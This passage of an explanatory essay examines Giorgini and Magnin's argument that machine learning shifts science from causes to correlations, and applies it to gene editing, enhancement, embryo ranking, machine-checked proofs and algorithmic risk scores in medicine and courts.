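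A better reason to treat the two differently is their effect on other people. Many vaccines also protect people who haven't taken them, by slowing the spread of a disease. A drug for long life mainly helps the person who takes it, and it may leave others worse off. Rodrigues argues that immortality on a planet with limited resources would end new generations. Longer lives would create a weaker version of this problem. About 130 million children are born each year. If that number held steady and people lived for 73 years on average, roughly today's figure, the world's population would settle at about 9.5 billion. If they lived for 130 years, it would settle at about 17 billion. To prevent the increase, people would need to have little more than half as many children.

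Fewer newcomers would be a loss, though birth rates are already falling in much of the world without any such drug. But that loss depends on numbers and policies, and it does not show that a woman who wants to live to 140 has misunderstood what a person is.

The argument's most directly relevant claim for this drug is that people receive creation together and have to share it. The Commission adds that history cannot be fulfilled without justice for its victims and attention to the weakest. By that standard, the drug could be acceptable in a country whose health service supplied it to everyone, but unacceptable in one where the rich lived to 140 and their cleaners died at 80.

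## How Giorgini and Magnin judge technologies that remake life

Suppose a machine had found the ageing drug by searching millions of medical records, and nobody could say why it worked. Giorgini and Magnin's 2021 book is largely about situations like this. They think digital systems are changing what people accept as knowledge, and they worry most when the same systems guide the making of living things. They did the research at the Lille chair on science, faith and integral ecology, which Magnin directs with Paulo Rodrigues, according to Université catholique de Lille's *Research Chair in Emerging Worlds*. Rodrigues is therefore a close colleague, though Giorgini and Magnin may not share all of his arguments about limits.

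### From causes to correlations

For Giorgini and Magnin, a scientist wants to know what causes what, and looks for truths, even provisional ones, by testing hypotheses and theories with experiments. But a living cell or an economy has so many interacting parts that nobody can calculate its future from equations. A machine learning program instead searches a large body of data for correlations, or quantities that tend to vary together, and uses them to predict what will happen next. Giorgini and Magnin describe this as predicting without really understanding why.

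Others had welcomed the change. In a 2008 passage quoted by the podcast *ia en recherche*, Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, wrote that correlation was replacing causation and that science could advance without coherent models. Ganascia (2022), in *Enjeux épistémologiques de la science des données*, describes a continuing dispute over whether correlations are now enough.

Correlations are enough for some purposes. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model associated asthma with a lower risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The correlation was real and could have been used to forecast deaths under the existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic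 patients in danger.

Ignorance of causes matters most when someone intervenes, as in changing a genome. This point supports Giorgini and Magnin's worry about biotechnology better than their general remarks about truth do.

### From assistant to pilot

Giorgini and Magnin call a digital tool an assistant while it helps scientists test their own ideas. It becomes the pilot when scientists follow its predictions and no longer understand in depth what they are making. Giorgini and Magnin expect this to happen in economics and finance as well as in biotechnology, which they describe as an attempt to rebuild nature.

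A good example came after their book, in September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes produced working viruses, and nobody had worked out beforehand why those sixteen would succeed. But people had chosen the kind of virus, built about 300 of the designs and tested them on bacteria to find the ones that worked.

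Whether a tool is a pilot therefore depends partly on what people do with its output. A hospital can require a doctor to confirm each diagnosis a program proposes, but a tired doctor may simply accept the program's diagnosis.

Giorgini and Magnin think the change will probably spread through society. They call the result an "algorithmic civilisation", in which people accept what machine statistics reveal as true and just instead of demonstrating it. They chose the strong word "civilisation" because they expect customs and moral ideas to change along with science. Their central question is what place human beings would have in such a society.

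### The body as something to optimise

Their argument about knowledge applies to enhancement because an engineer who treats a body as data must choose a quantity to improve. In his 2018 article on the cyborg, Magnin says that engineers reduce living things to a few chosen functions so that they can control and optimize them. He sees little harm in doing this to bacteria, but he objects when transhumanists look at people in the same way and see only biological performance to increase.

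Parents can already buy something close to what he fears. By 2025, American companies were offering to predict the intelligence of embryos from their DNA, so that a couple could choose which one to implant. The predictions rest on thousands of correlations between genetic variants and test results or years of schooling. Many of these correlations shrink when researchers compare siblings, because they partly reflect the families in which people grew up. A clinic using these predictions does not edit embryos, but it ranks them by a score it cannot fully explain.

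Catholic teaching has since moved in the same direction. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*. *La grandeur de la personne humaine face aux promesses de l'IA* (2026), a French church summary of its third chapter published by catechese.catholique.fr, lists the idea of a human being "to optimise" among the false myths of transhumanism. It also quotes Leo's remark that an algorithm's error is to be corrected, while a person's error can begin a deep change.

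Treating a body as data does not require a crude goal. A cardiologist who adjusts a pacemaker is also optimising, and she can include the patient's comfort among her aims. Giorgini and Magnin themselves discuss using AI against diseases linked to gut bacteria, where the data may help doctors see more of the body's complexity. A single score that stands in for a whole person does deserve suspicion, especially when the person who chose the score does not have to live with the result.

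### A proactive ethics

Giorgini and Magnin want to replace a "reductive", defensive ethics with a proactive one. They probably mean that ethicists should help decide what researchers build, as well as list the dangers of finished products. Magnin already held something like this view in 2014. In the proceedings of the Semaines sociales de France, Denis Vinckier, who chaired the regional branch, credits him with the idea that people need to "co-create" ethics on the major questions of the day.

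This ambition is sensible because a company that has spent ten years on a treatment will rarely drop it when a committee objects. But ethicists who join a project early may come to depend on it for money and status. Guillebaud's complaint that investors steer research also applies to such ethicists.

Giorgini and Magnin also use the temptations of Christ to think about technology and evil. In Matthew's Gospel, the devil invites Jesus to turn stones into bread, to throw himself from the temple so that angels will catch him, and to accept all the kingdoms of the world in return for worship. These can easily be matched with technologies that promise to end need, remove physical danger and give power over others, though this matching is a reconstruction. The story is more useful when read alongside Jesus's later multiplication of loaves for a hungry crowd. On that reading, making bread is fine,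 and what matters is whom the power serves and what someone gives up to get it. A Christian engineer could examine her motives this way, but she would still need another way to judge a treatment's effects.

The wider framework of integral ecology, Pope Francis's 2015 teaching on caring for nature and people together, takes those effects into account. A gene drive is a good test of it. Researchers alter a mosquito so that nearly all its offspring inherit a chosen gene, such as one that blocks malaria. The gene could then spread through a wild population within dozens of generations. In *Enjeux éthiques de CRISPR Cas 9*, slides for a workshop in Toulouse, Magnin (2017) welcomes the aim but asks for more studies first, because the change may be irreversible and may disturb other species.

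His caution is reasonable, but malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so delay also harms people. Integral ecology requires considering both the children and the ecosystem, but it does not specify how much ecological risk to accept for each life saved.

On this basis Giorgini and Magnin propose seven ethical foundations for digital technosciences. Their introduction and table of contents mention the seven but don't list them, nor does the abstract of Magnin's 2024 article. Márcio Fabri dos Anjos says in his foreword that they are meant to protect and promote human life and its surroundings, with dignity, sustainability and a good quality of life. They may overlap with the five criteria for AI that catechese.catholique.fr takes from Leo's encyclical (dignity, the common good, social justice, reliability and transparency).

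### Gene editing, to heal and to enhance

Giorgini and Magnin discuss the gene-editing technique CRISPR as an example of the change in knowledge. It is in one respect an odd choice, because biologists understand its basic mechanism well. A strand of RNA guides the enzyme Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. When the cell repairs the break, it may disable a gene or take in a new piece of DNA. Giorgini and Magnin are more likely worried about not knowing which gene to cut and what else will change.

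Magnin mentions beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin, and describes the goal as getting rid of "its gene". The CRISPR treatment that British regulators approved in November 2023 instead gets the body to make the foetal form of haemoglobin again. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, disable a switch that normally turns off this form after birth, and return the cells after chemotherapy has made room in the bone marrow. In the main trial, 32 of 35 patients then went at least a year without a transfusion.

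Geneticists had found the switch by noticing that variants of one gene, *BCL11A*, correlated with levels of foetal haemoglobin. Experiments then showed that the gene causes the change. So correlations can lead researchers to causes as well as replace them.

Magnin's documented criteria favour this treatment. He writes *pourquoi pas* ("why not") about using CRISPR as a last chance to cure a grave disease. He also wants a technology to respect and promote the unity of body, psyche and spirit in their surroundings, and freeing patients from regular transfusions plausibly does that. Access is a problem from the standpoint of integral ecology, because the American list price is 2.2 million dollars and most children with the disease are born in poorer countries. A proactive ethicist might therefore press for a version that doctors could inject directly, without chemotherapy or a specialised transplant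 unit.

The myostatin gene restrains muscle growth, and in 2004 doctors described an unusually muscular German boy in whom neither copy worked. Disabling the gene with CRISPR might make a healthy adult who wants more strength stronger, through a mechanism biologists already know. Magnin calls augmenting humans according to their desires "another matter" and asks how far people can be the designers of their own evolution. He does not answer the question, but in 2018 he wrote that the aim of increasing human abilities is not necessarily negative.

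His criterion of unity does not settle the question. Extra muscle might feed an athlete's obsession, or it might let an old man keep climbing his own stairs. The old man's case is also close to therapy. *Questions épistémologiques et éthiques sur les techniques appliquées au génome humain* (2018) points out that medicine sometimes improves people who have no illness, and that enhancement can address a therapeutic concern.

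Editing genes that affect memory would be a different case for now. Thousands of variants each seem to have a tiny influence on mental abilities, and researchers know most of them only through correlations. Precaution, another of Magnin's criteria, clearly rules out editing these variants, but that objection would weaken as researchers learned more about them.

Magnin cites a firmer limit in law. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine that France has ratified, permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of descendants.

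| Use of CRISPR | Magnin's position | Oviedo Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Curing a grave disease in one patient | "Why not", as a last resort | Permitted |
| Preventing a disease by editing an embryo | No verdict of his own, but he cites a UNESCO committee's call for a moratorium on heritable editing | Prohibited |
| Raising an ability in one adult | "Another matter", without an explicit ban | Prohibited |
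| Raising an ability by editing an embryo | "Another matter", and the moratorium would apply | Prohibited |

France's national ethics committee, the CCNE (2021), notes that some countries, even in Europe, have not ratified these rules, and that the birth of gene-edited twin girls in China broke the ban on heritable changes. The scientist responsible, He Jiankui, had tried to make the twins resistant to HIV. They had no disease to cure, so his experiment also shows how easily prevention turns into giving healthy people a new ability.

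Catholic thinkers may be withholding a verdict deliberately. Discussing Leo's encyclical in an interview republished by the Italian foundation Astrid, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro says the Church offers criteria for discernment and no "definitive word" on specific questions. Such criteria are useful to a patient or a hospital committee with time to deliberate. But a regulator must approve or refuse the muscle treatment, and two careful regulators could apply Magnin's criteria and disagree.

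### Can machines demonstrate?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its models had written. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) by the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem, but after that nobody needs to trust the model or know how it arrived at the idea.

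This refutes the general claim that truth will no longer be demonstrated once people rely on learning machines. The model learned from statistics, yet it produced proofs that are stricter in form than most human ones, because mathematicians rarely write out every step. But the worry about understanding remains, since a correct proof can leave its readers with little idea of why the theorem is true.

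Doctors rely on randomised trials to tell whether a drug works, because medicine has no axioms from which to prove it. These trials assign the treatment by chance, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. A trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. Giorgini and Magnin are wrong if they think that acting without knowing why is new, but they are right to worry about predictions that nobody tests. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it had missed two thirds of the cases among their patients.

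Proofs help even less with the claim about justice. Some American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016, researchers proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot both indicate the same risk in each group and make mistakes equally often in each. People have to choose which kind of fairness matters more, because that question can't be settled with statistics or Lean.

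Defendants also need reasons they can contest. Also in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider such a score when sentencing Eric Loomis, although the company that sold it kept its method secret. Loomis could challenge the facts that went into the score, but he could not find out how much each had counted against him.
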